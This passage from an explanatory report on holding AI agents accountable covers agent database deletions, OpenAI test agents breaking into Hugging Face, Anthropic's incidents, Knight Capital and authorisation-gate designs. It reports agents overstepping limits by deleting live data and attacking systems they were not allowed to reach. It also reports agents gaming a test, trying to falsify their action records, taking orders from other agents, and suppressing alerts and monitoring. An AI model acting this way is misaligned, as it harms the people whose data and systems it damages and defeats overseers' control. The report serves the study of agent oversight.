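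The ruling compensated Moffatt but could not prevent his loss. It will prevent similar losses only if other companies check what their chatbots promise because they expect to pay for mistakes. An award of C$812 is a weak incentive on its own, though the prospect of many similar claims might be a stronger one.

### More deletions in 2026

Causation was much less simple in April 2026, when an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that it hit a credential problem during a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted the data. The volume turned out to hold the live database, and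 the deletion took about nine seconds.

The agent had found a token on the user's machine, a stored credential for Railway's services that gave access to everything in the customer's account. In Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway explains that its website delayed such deletions by 48 hours so that users could undo them, but the route the agent used deleted data immediately. The backups disappeared from view as well. PocketOS had a 30-hour outage, and its founder, Jeremy Crane, spent a day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records and emails, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Railway recovered the data about two days after the deletion.

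The agent had written instructions never to guess, and never to run destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user asked. It guessed, and it deleted the data in a way that the git rule did not explicitly mention. As Jarmak says of a database deletion, a warning in the prompt does not remove any of an agent's capabilities.

PocketOS had some of the safeguards that others had adopted after 2025. It kept testing and production apart, as Replit now does, but the token let the agent cross from testing into production. Railway had a way to undo deletions, but it did not cover the route the agent took. The agent could delete live data without any check like Amazon's peer review, and Crane complained that it was not even asked to confirm. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to every route.

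Railway says that a token with the right scope existed but that its website did not make the choice obvious. The Daily WTF, a site about software failures, disputes how much that token would have helped. According to the site, even Railway's narrowest token could do anything within one environment, so a token made for changing web-address settings in production could also delete production data. If so, PocketOS could not have fully protected itself by choosing its token more carefully, and only Railway could have offered finer permissions.

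An airworthiness directive carries the lesson of one crash to every aircraft of the type. Replit's repair protected only Replit's customers, and Railway added its own safeguard only after its own customer had lost data. The later cases of 2026 have a similar pattern, although the reports of them are thinner:

- In July, Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one. It had unrestricted rights, and backups saved only part of the data, as Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports.
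- In September, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*.
- An unsupervised agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped a finished television season weeks before its release, erasing months of work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

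The September case shows that instructions can fail even when an agent is fully disposed to obey them. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, reports that the user had told the agent to modify only a test copy. The agent misread where the copy ended because of a Windows feature that makes one folder lead to another. An account without permission to delete the real files would have prevented the deletion.

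None of this shows how often agents destroy data. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases of damage by agents with no attacker involved, but Cyera is a security company that sells protection against such damage, and its count omits tasks that went well. Safeguards can also work after a deletion. On 4 November 2026, Claude deleted a syllabus and a year of lecture notes belonging to William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, who had asked it to renumber some pages. Cross reports that Baude recovered the files because the file-storage service Dropbox had kept earlier versions where Claude could not reach them.

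## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

The agents at Replit and Amazon damaged systems that their users or owners had let them into. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company, Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face had not permitted the attack, and OpenAI had not told the agents to carry it out. The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private code repositories and took credentials for several internal services. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered the models and data it offers to the public.

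Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before anyone knew whose agents had broken in. OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) on 26 August, together with a longer technical report. The same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reports what they learned from the agents' messages and recorded reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

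### A test of attacking skill

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can attack software. In each task, an agent must retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag", from a target program by exploiting one specified weakness. OpenAI uses the results to decide what safeguards a model needs. To measure the models' full ability, it switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out attacks.

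About 95 per cent of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. It was instructed to use only the specified weakness and warned that it would fail if it used another method.

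Many of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and agents that had run out of legitimate options began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 found they could exchange messages through a shared internal service, and they sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

OpenAI (2026) said at first that the agents were looking for the test solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test was marked. The agents had already worked out the flags without attacking the targets. But some had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed that a marking program would check the record of their actions and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have passed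 with the flags they already had, without the attack.

Their mistake is useful evidence about accountability after the act. The agents expected a review of how they had obtained their answers, and many responded by trying to falsify the record. At least a fifth of the agents METR studied showed a clear interest in altering their records, and about 7 per cent succeeded in small tests. An agent with an impossible task would have failed if it had been honest, so the expected review gave it little reason to follow the rules.

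### Whose permission the agents had

OpenAI controlled the test targets, so it could authorise attacks on them. It gave each agent authority to exploit only one weakness in one target. The agents understood this limit. One of them reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." In the transcripts they checked, Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had concluded attacking Hugging Face was part of its task.

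OpenAI had not authorised the agents to talk to each other either, but its technical settings did not always prevent it. According to OpenAI, agents had set up an earlier message board in May without breaking into anything. They left notes for each other using a shared login that OpenAI had given them for another purpose. The login allowed more than OpenAI had authorised, just as the purchasing clerk's login allows larger payments than the contract does.

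The agents had no authority at Hugging Face. OpenAI had no right to attack Hugging Face, so it could not have delegated one to them. The agents started with credentials that some of Hugging Face's users had left exposed on the internet. These were valid, so Hugging Face's systems accepted them, much as a cash machine pays a thief who has the card and the PIN. The agents then found flaws that gave them much more access than those users had.

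By this time the agents were also accepting permission from each other. One stopped before running commands on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions covered only the test target. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first one carried on, reasoning, "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" The agents could also restrain each other. One that wanted to email the owner of a private dataset asked the others for consent, and dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it as manipulative.

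On 13 July, after a case of mistaken identity on the message board, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically so that others could check who had sent an order. At least 19 agents published keys for checking the signatures, and the agents sent 429 signed messages. A valid signature proved only which agent had sent an order, and no agent had the right to give it. An authorisation gate has the same weakness if it checks that an approval is genuine without tracing it to a person entitled to approve the action.

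A few agents refused to take part in the attack, but none alerted a human. Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered alerting one. Some of these decided reporting was not their task, and others saw no easy way to do it.

### Checks that were missing from the test

Isolation from the internet was a built-in limit on what the agents could reach, but it failed because they found previously unknown flaws. Once they got past it, nothing checked whether the system they were attacking was the one target OpenAI had approved.

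OpenAI already had a tool that might have helped, the "auto-review" system it offers to customers. Before a command that needs extra permissions runs, a second model examines it and can block it or ask the user. When OpenAI later tried auto-review on records from the incident, the system flagged most of the dangerous actions. OpenAI also had monitors that read agents' reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it had not applied them to these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be generous, since OpenAI has improved the monitors with hindsight.

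Ordinary instructions would also have helped. OpenAI found that using the instructions and surrounding software of its public products could reduce the tendency to attack systems outside the test more than a hundredfold. If that reduction had applied evenly, about seven agents would have attacked Hugging Face instead of 700. Seven might have achieved much less, because the agents relied heavily on each other's discoveries. But a single agent found the exposed credentials and shared them with the rest.

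OpenAI had a good reason to switch off some safeguards, because a filter that refuses every attack would have ruined a test of attacking skill. But a check that blocked attacks on anything except the test target would not have interfered with the test.

Hugging Face's investigators tried to analyse the intruders' commands with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Although Hugging Face had every right to study an attack on its own systems, it had to use a model that it could run on its own computers instead. Filters of this kind check the content of a request, but they cannot determine whether the person making it is entitled to do so, or whether the system under attack is a legitimate target.

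### Two months of warnings

The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's account.

| 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet without permission | An OpenAI team saw some of this |
| 26–27 June | Took control of a shared internal service during an ExploitGym test | OpenAI's on-call staff investigated an alert and let the test continue |
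| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the known routes and resumed testing |
| 8 July | Set up a new message board and reached the internet again | |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected them and locked them out |
| 16–17 July | Continued attacking OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face announced the attack; OpenAI asked whether it had affected OpenAI's data |
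| 19 July | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led OpenAI to investigate |
| 20–21 July | | OpenAI linked the two attacks, told Hugging Face and announced its involvement |

Hugging Face noticed the break-in first, through a monitoring system that uses AI to sort security alerts. It later recovered records of about 17,600 actions the agents took over four and a half days, including about two and a half days inside its systems. OpenAI found out a week after Hugging Face had locked the agents out, and only because the agents had also attacked OpenAI. On 17 July, OpenAI was still contacting Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. Three days later, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of those credentials.

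OpenAI had a good opportunity to prevent the attack two weeks before it began. On 27 June its on-call staff correctly traced the suspicious activity to ExploitGym and to an improvised message board, but advised that there was no need to stop the test. When the service failed a week later, the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. As at Boeing, important information within the company did not reach the people who could act on it. But OpenAI ran every copy of the agents itself, so it could have stopped them all without waiting for a regulator.

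People reviewed the agents' conduct before the agents reached Hugging Face, and let them continue. This does not fit the claim that people wait until a machine has done harm to ask whether it was entitled to act.

### Anthropic's four incidents

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Claude Mythos 5, for example, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

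All four disclosures came after OpenAI's announcement of 21 July, but an incident disclosed on 30 July may have happened weeks earlier, before the announcement, so the timing does not show that Anthropic ignored a warning. Anthropic's disclosures also came too late to help OpenAI, whose agents had lost their access to Hugging Face by 13 July.

OpenAI also had broader warnings from elsewhere. According to The Decoder, a METR report published in May documented dozens of incidents of agent misbehaviour across the major AI companies. OpenAI's own alerts in May and June were more specific, though, and should have counted for more.

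OpenAI's agents had accurate instructions and knew that they were exceeding them, whereas Anthropic's models had been given false information, and their attacks would have been permissible if the simulation had been real. Asking such a model whether its target was authorised would not have helped much, because it could have sincerely answered yes. A check outside the model that compared the target's address with a list of test machines would have worked even if the model was mistaken, as long as the list did not repeat the error made in setting up the network.

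### "Rogue" models and human choices

Early news reports, such as Fatimah's *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026), described the Hugging Face attack as the work of a model that had rebelled. DeBardeleben, who argues that machines lack the personal stake that makes humans careful, rejects this description because the deployment determined what the model could reach. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, likewise separates what the models did from what the surrounding system permitted. Anthropic accepts that its configuration mistake contributed to its own incidents, but also faults its models' behavior.

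DeBardeleben's explanation fits Anthropic's incidents better than OpenAI's. Anthropic connected its models to the internet by mistake, whereas OpenAI had tried to keep its agents off the internet and they defeated its controls. Many of them then attacked Hugging Face while recognising that this was outside their task, which is hard to explain unless something was wrong with their dispositions.

OpenAI agrees that its agents were misaligned and traces this partly to training. A training run that contributed to the internal model rewarded agents for cheating in increasingly complex ways. People designed that training, so one can call the agents misaligned and still hold OpenAI responsible.

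If the main problem is the agents' reach, companies should isolate tests better and check each target. If it is their disposition, companies should train agents to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust orders from other agents. OpenAI says it is doing both. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent joined the attack, although a few others refused. A company that runs thousands of copies of a model cannot rely on every copy to refuse.

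Limiting what the model can reach should come first in this kind of test. The company runs the test because it does not yet know how dangerous the model is, so it can't assume the model will behave well. But isolation alone was not enough to stop agents that were good at finding flaws, and better training would at least mean that fewer of them looked for them.

### Who has made OpenAI answer

OpenAI invited Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, who works for the AI safety group Redwood Research, to spend six days at its offices. It gave them about 1,300 transcripts, and they questioned nine of its researchers. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models for the analysis. This gave outsiders an unusually detailed view of the incident. Under OpenAI's terms, however, the investigation did not cover whether the company's safeguards were effective, how training had produced the behaviour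 or whether the planned remedies would work. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report.

The investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They say they cannot rule out that it misled them. They also acknowledge considering, while editing, whether their report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. The NTSB, by contrast, does not need an airline's invitation to investigate a crash. On 28 July, the day before it agreed the scope of this investigation with OpenAI, METR called on AI companies to log such incidents and submit the most serious to deeper investigation, ideally by independent researchers.

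OpenAI stopped all use of the internal model and paused part of the training of its latest models. On 26 August, its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. OpenAI now requires monitoring of agents' reasoning in all tests that give its most capable models access to tools. Staff had let the test continue on 27 June, but after the most severe alerts they are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

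That would probably be fast enough to limit a similar attack, since the agents took almost 13 hours to get from one Hugging Face server to administrative control across several clusters. But the rule works only if an alert goes off. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that in early October OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Any monitor therefore has to run where the agents can't interfere with it.

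In August, within weeks of the attack, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had already approved OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 under a binding agreement, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report. The agreement, a form of external authority over OpenAI, required an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, but it did not prevent the attack.

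Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about their safety. His main legal theory is public nuisance, an old claim against conduct that harms or endangers the community, such as polluting a river. He wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from those he calls risky.

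Much of the case is likely to depend on whether OpenAI should have foreseen the attack. Bonta calls it "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). OpenAI's published account supports his claim, because it describes the signs that staff saw in May and June. OpenAI could reply that the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws, but that doesn't explain why it let the test continue after the first alert.

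OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. The first point is a reasonable complaint about fairness, but it may weaken OpenAI's position on foreseeability, because it is hard to call a danger unforeseeable when every major lab has identified it.

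*California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) quotes Bonta as saying, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines." He and DeBardeleben agree on that point. His claims are still allegations, and the lawsuit can't undo the break-in, but a court order could require OpenAI to keep specific safeguards in place during future tests. At present, OpenAI can decide for itself whether to relax the changes it has made.

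## Knight Capital and the rule requiring checks before each trade

OpenAI largely chose its own safeguards for the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. US stockbrokers have less freedom, because since 2011 the law has required them to check every order automatically before it reaches an exchange and to block any that fail. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, adopted this Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5) in November 2010. Less than two years later, Knight Capital, a broker subject to the rule, lost more than $460 million in one morning because of an old piece of software.

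### What a broker must check

Only registered brokers can be members of a US stock exchange, so every investor's order arrives there under some broker's identification code. By 2010 some brokers were lending their codes to customers such as hedge funds, whose orders then went straight to the exchange. Traders called this "naked" access if nobody checked the orders on the way. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the document that adopted the rule, put an end to it. A broker must now have controls that do the following:

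- **Limit exposure:** reject an order that would take a customer past a credit limit, or the broker itself past a capital limit, that the broker set in advance.
- **Catch errors:** reject orders with an implausible price or size, and orders that look like duplicates. A trader who wants 2,000 shares at $2 might type 2 shares at $2,000.
- **Enforce restrictions:** reject orders in securities that the customer or broker may not trade, and keep unapproved people off the trading systems.
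- **Apply market rules:** reject orders that would break rules a broker can obey only beforehand, such as a halt in trading.

Brokers choose their own limits, which must be "reasonably designed" for their business. But they must count the orders they have sent toward those limits, not only completed trades. One firm asked to count only completed trades, and the SEC refused because a fast program can commit a broker to far more than it can afford before the results come back. A broker may discount orders that are unlikely to lead to a trade. It may also divide a limit among exchanges, such as $200,000 at each of five exchanges for a customer with a $1 million limit, but it can't move an unused allowance from one exchange to another.

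The checks must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". Some brokers had accepted customers' assurances that they had their own controls, and the SEC objected that such a customer "would be policing itself". A broker may buy the software from a supplier independent of the customer, but only the broker's staff may adjust the limits. As an exception, a broker may assign certain regulatory checks by written contract to a customer that is itself a registered broker and knows the final investor better, although the first broker remains responsible for them.

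The SEC decided that checks after the trade were inadequate, mainly because trading programs could send over 1,000 orders a second. At that rate, a faulty program sending orders for 300 shares at $20 each would place 120,000 orders worth $720 million if nobody noticed for two minutes. The SEC also worried that one broker's error could spread through the market, because share prices had fallen by more than 5 per cent within minutes on 6 May 2010 before recovering. Brokers were already legally responsible for every trade under their code, so the SEC could have relied on penalties, but a penalty is a poor remedy for damage on that scale because a bankrupt broker cannot pay it.

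Under the rule, brokers still look for fraud and manipulation after trades are completed, when orders that each looked normal may together form a suspicious pattern.

### Forty-five minutes on 1 August 2012

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. Its order router, SMARS, took each customer's order and split it into smaller ones, which it sent to exchanges and other trading venues. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the case, traces the failure back nine years. (Knight accepted the settlement without admitting or denying the findings.)

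In 2003 Knight stopped using a SMARS function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. The function included a counter that stopped the router from sending more small orders once the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the software and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

In July 2012 Knight prepared new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would start on 1 August. The code reused the software switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician copied the code to only seven of the eight SMARS servers. Nobody checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

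The first warnings came at about 8 a.m. on 1 August. Before the market opened at 9.30, one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

Once trading began, the eighth server ran Power Peg without its counter, so it kept sending small orders long after it had filled the customers' original ones. Knight's technology team looked for the fault while SMARS was still connected to the market. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and Power Peg then started on those servers too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system.

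Knight took about 45 minutes to stop the orders. By then SMARS had turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold short about $3.15 billion of others. It eventually lost more than $460 million on these positions. The SEC's penalty was $12 million, about 2.6 per cent of the loss.

### A limit that nothing enforced

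Knight bore nearly all the cost of its own error, although its orders moved the market and gave some other investors worse prices and others better ones. The firm stood to lose hundreds of millions of dollars and could have avoided the loss by having a second technician check eight servers. A larger fine would have added little to its reasons for taking care, so weak incentives do not explain the failure.

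Knight did not recognize that this part of its software could cause a large loss, even after a smaller accident. In October 2011, one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate live prices, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but it did not consider whether its other systems could send bad orders. Although the loss gave Knight a strong incentive to prevent a repeat, it did little to prevent a different kind of accident.

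Knight had no working limit in the path of the orders. A customer's order authorised Knight to trade a certain number of shares, and that authority ended once Knight had traded them. Another part of Knight's software had recorded that the orders were complete, but it did not pass this information to SMARS. Power Peg's old counter had been designed to stop further orders at that point, but Knight had accidentally disabled it in 2005.

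Knight did have other checks, but most of them examined orders before they entered SMARS. Those checks could not detect the error because the 212 orders were ordinary customer orders when they were checked, and the error arose later, inside SMARS. SMARS itself applied a price limit of 9.5 per cent above or below the market, but the limit did not cover customer orders for the opening auction, and all 212 were orders of that kind.

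The unwanted shares collected in an internal account called the 33 Account. Knight had given the account a $2 million limit but had not linked it to any control that could stop orders. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen soon after the market opened. The screen did not show the limit or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the growing positions were coming from.

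The final positions were worth about $6.65 billion, over 3,000 times the $2 million limit. At that morning's average rate, SMARS would have passed the limit in less than a second. An automatic stop set that low might have caused many false alarms on ordinary days, but even one set at $100 million would have halted SMARS after about 40 seconds. On the rough assumption that losses also grew at a steady rate, Knight would have lost around $7 million instead of $460 million. Knight could have built an automatic stop, because one of its trading groups already had strategies that shut down automatically when they lost too much.

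### Why the law did not prevent the loss

The SEC had required brokers to block erroneous orders since July 2011. It postponed the requirement to enforce credit and capital limits until 30 November 2011, according to FindKnowDo's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2011), but that requirement had also been in force for eight months when Knight's router failed.

Knight had tried to comply. Its compliance department reviewed the firm's controls before the first deadline and concluded that they satisfied the rule. But the reviewers mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each one worked. They didn't consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned, or that the monitoring screen could not block an order. The rule also requires a broker's chief executive to certify every year that the controls comply. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive instead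 signed a statement that the firm had "processes" to comply, without noticing the difference.

The Market Access Rule was an external authority for Knight's router, much like a company's spending policy. It required Knight to check each order before sending it, but no exchange refused Knight's orders because the checks were missing. The SEC could enforce the rule by inspecting Knight beforehand or punishing it afterwards, and it did the latter. A test that fed a fault into a copy of SMARS would probably have revealed the missing checks, since the reviewers' main mistake was to check the controls they knew about instead of looking for ways orders could bypass them.

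A legal duty to build in checks gives firms a reason to install them, but firms can still put them in the wrong place. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to prevent harm by making such checks compulsory. The duty can still be useful, because Knight did not do what the rule required, and a firm that had complied would have lost far less.

### Enforcement since Knight

The Knight case was the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013). Besides paying the fine, Knight had to hire an independent consultant to review how it released software and whether its capital limits could block orders automatically. In *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, the law firm WilmerHale advised other brokers to consider whether their own controls and certifications were good enough. SEC staff published further guidance on the rule in April 2014.

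Larger firms have also broken the rule. Goldman Sachs agreed to pay $7 million in 2015 after sending about 16,000 mispriced options orders in less than an hour. In 2016 Merrill Lynch agreed to pay $12.5 million, partly because it had set some limits too high to be useful. For one stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day, it allowed single orders of up to 5 million. Unlike Knight's system, Merrill Lynch's blocked orders that exceeded its limit, but hardly any mistake would be large enough to reach it.

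The rule remains a routine part of supervision. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the US brokerage industry's own regulator, covered it again in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). According to ACA Global's *FINRA Releases 2026 Oversight Report Highlighting AI, Cybersecurity, and Compliance Risks*, brokers should set limits that suit their business and document any changes they make during the day.

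It is much harder to say how many losses the rule has prevented. The rule clearly outlawed naked access. But the SEC expected many brokers to meet most of the requirements with controls they already had, and those firms would have blocked many bad orders without the rule. Enforcement cases are also a biased sample, because blocked orders rarely become public. A fair test would compare the rate of erroneous trades before and after 2011, adjusting for the growth of automated trading.

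### AI agents in finance

For share trading, the Market Access Rule probably already covers AI agents. It applies to every order sent under a broker's identifying code, whether a person, an ordinary program or an AI agent decided to send it. FINRA similarly holds that its own rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool (Mayer Brown, 2025). If a customer's trading agent malfunctioned as SMARS did, its orders should therefore be checked against the broker's limits before reaching an exchange.

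An agent at a financial firm may also move cash, change account details or give advice, and the rule does not require a check on any of these. In June 2026, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee asked the SEC's chairman how the agency viewed agentic trading and advice on retail brokerage platforms, according to Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents*. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) explains that Robinhood's new AI trading tools prompted the questions.

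Regulators have so far mostly given advice on these other actions. FINRA suggested in December 2025 that AI agents may need new kinds of oversight, such as tracking what they do and restricting the systems they can reach, according to Sidley's *FINRA Issues 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). A year later, FINRA was still urging brokers to tighten their controls on AI, according to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026). US bank regulators were more cautious. Their April 2026 guidance on the risks of banks' models excludes generative and agentic AI, although banks remain responsible for governing them, as *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) notes. The paper also cites a joint advisory from US and allied cybersecurity agencies that comes closer to the Market Access Rule, recommending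 checks on an agent's permissions each time it acts, not only when it starts up.

In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board's draft guidance for financial firms worldwide called for human approval of high-risk actions and limits on what AI agents can do, as The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* reported. The draft was not binding. An approval requirement can work at the moment of action if the payment software enforces it, so Erik P's objection that all the draft's controls for agents worked before or after the action goes too far.

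Under the final version, published on 15 October, firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports that the Board dropped a recommendation to treat AI as "synthetic employees" and instead warned that agents may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

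Approval triggers suit large, infrequent transactions, such as a single transfer of $5 million. Triggers based only on trade size would have done little at Knight, because the average unwanted trade was for about 100 shares. A person could not have reviewed 4 million of them in 45 minutes either. To stop this kind of error, a firm has to keep a running total of the commitments its agent has made and automatically block further actions when the total reaches a limit.

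## Proposals to check an AI agent's authority before each action

The Market Access Rule makes stockbrokers check one kind of action, an order to trade. In 2026 several engineers proposed similar checks for anything an AI agent might do, from paying a supplier to deleting a file. The United States has applied the same idea to nuclear weapons since the 1960s.

A permissive action link is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from arming until someone enters the correct code. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) records President Kennedy's decision to buy such locks for every nuclear weapon in NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held it. The locks guard against thieves, disobedient officers and allies acting without authorization. Some early models were electromechanical switches with a four-digit code.

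A lock on a nuclear weapon can stop an officer who disobeys an order not to fire. Outsiders cannot easily judge how strong the locks are, because governments publish little about them. Nobody has ever set off a nuclear weapon without authority, but that was also true before the locks existed. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who wanted the weapons ready for use, objected that no single device could increase both safety and readiness.

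A permissive action link checks only whether the code is correct, so it opens for a thief who has the code and for a president who orders an unlawful attack. An authorisation gate for AI agents has the same limit, because it applies whatever rules people give it. Who may write those rules is a separate question, which the Pentagon and Anthropic have taken to court.

### What the gate checks

Suppose an agent in a company's accounts department proposes to pay a supplier $8,000. In a gated system the agent cannot send the money itself, because only the gate can release a payment. The agent submits a request, and the gate checks four things:

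1. Identity: which agent is making the request, and for whom it acts.
2. Scope: whether the agent's authority covers this kind of action, this supplier and this amount.
3. Current validity: whether the authority has expired or somebody has withdrawn it.
4. Context: for example, whether the bank has flagged the supplier's account, or the agent has already spent the day's budget.

The gate then allows the payment, refuses it, or suspends it until a person approves or missing information arrives, and it records the decision in each case. In the version that Erik P proposed to a US standards agency in January 2026, each record names the rules the gate applied and contains a code computed from the previous record, so altering an old entry breaks the chain of codes. The gate logs refusals with a reason, which helps investigators notice an agent that keeps trying something it isn't allowed to do.

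Erik P would also tie each credential to the agent's exact configuration, including its model, tools and settings. If an engineer swaps the model, the credential stops working until somebody approves the new configuration.

An approval must also be tied to one particular request. *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* (Bucci, Caballero and Karp) describes a deployed system that signed permissions and requests separately. An attacker took a valid set of permissions and attached a different request to it. The engineers fixed the flaw by making one signature cover both the permissions and the request.

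### A payment approved at 9:00 and attempted at 9:10

The timing of the check matters as much as its content. Suppose a manager approves the $8,000 payment at 9:00, then learns at 9:05 that the supplier's bank details are false and withdraws her approval. The agent, working through a queue, attempts the payment at 9:10.

| Time | Event | With a check at issue | With a check at execution |
|---|---|---|---|
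| 9:00 | Manager approves | The gate verifies the approval and issues a pass that lasts until 9:30 | The approvals register shows "approved" |
| 9:05 | Manager withdraws approval | The register changes, but the pass still works | The register changes to "withdrawn" |
| 9:10 | Agent attempts payment | The payment software accepts the pass, and $8,000 leaves the account | The gate reads the register and refuses |

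Every component in the third column works as its designers intended. The pass is genuine and has not expired, but it records the manager's decision at 9:00. Security engineers call this a gap between time of check and time of use. Bucci and colleagues consider it a systemic weakness because many systems check authority when a session begins rather than before each action. People at the keyboard used to make up for this, because they usually stop when they hear that an approval has lapsed.

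A shorter pass would help, because one that lasted five minutes would have expired before 9:10, whatever the manager had done. But it would still have let a payment through if she had withdrawn her approval at 9:02 and the agent had acted at 9:03.

The check at execution also has weaknesses. If the manager withdraws approval by phoning a colleague who doesn't update the register until 9:15, the gate will still find an approval at 9:10 and make the payment. Even with a perfect register, a withdrawal and a payment may happen at almost the same instant, and Bucci and colleagues accept that this race is unavoidable.

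Sometimes nobody withdraws an approval that has lost its purpose. Another employee might have paid the same invoice by cheque at 9:05, and the gate will let the agent pay it again. Bucci and colleagues call this "ghost execution". They also worry about people who can no longer withdraw an approval, for example because of sudden illness. They want systems to establish, at the moment of action, whether the person behind a delegation can still change or revoke it. The aim is sensible, but they leave the method to future standards, and a bank rarely learns immediately that a customer has fallen ill.

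### The same request gets the same decision

Three proposals from 2026 turn the check at execution into a formal design. In January, Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, proposed a gate between an agent and every tool through which it can affect the outside world. The gate computes a function

*B*(*A*, *P*, *S*) = PERMIT, DEFER or DENY

where *A* is the proposed action, *P* is the policy and *S* is the current state of the system, including approvals and budgets. The action takes place if and only if the result is PERMIT. DEFER suspends it, typically until a person approves.

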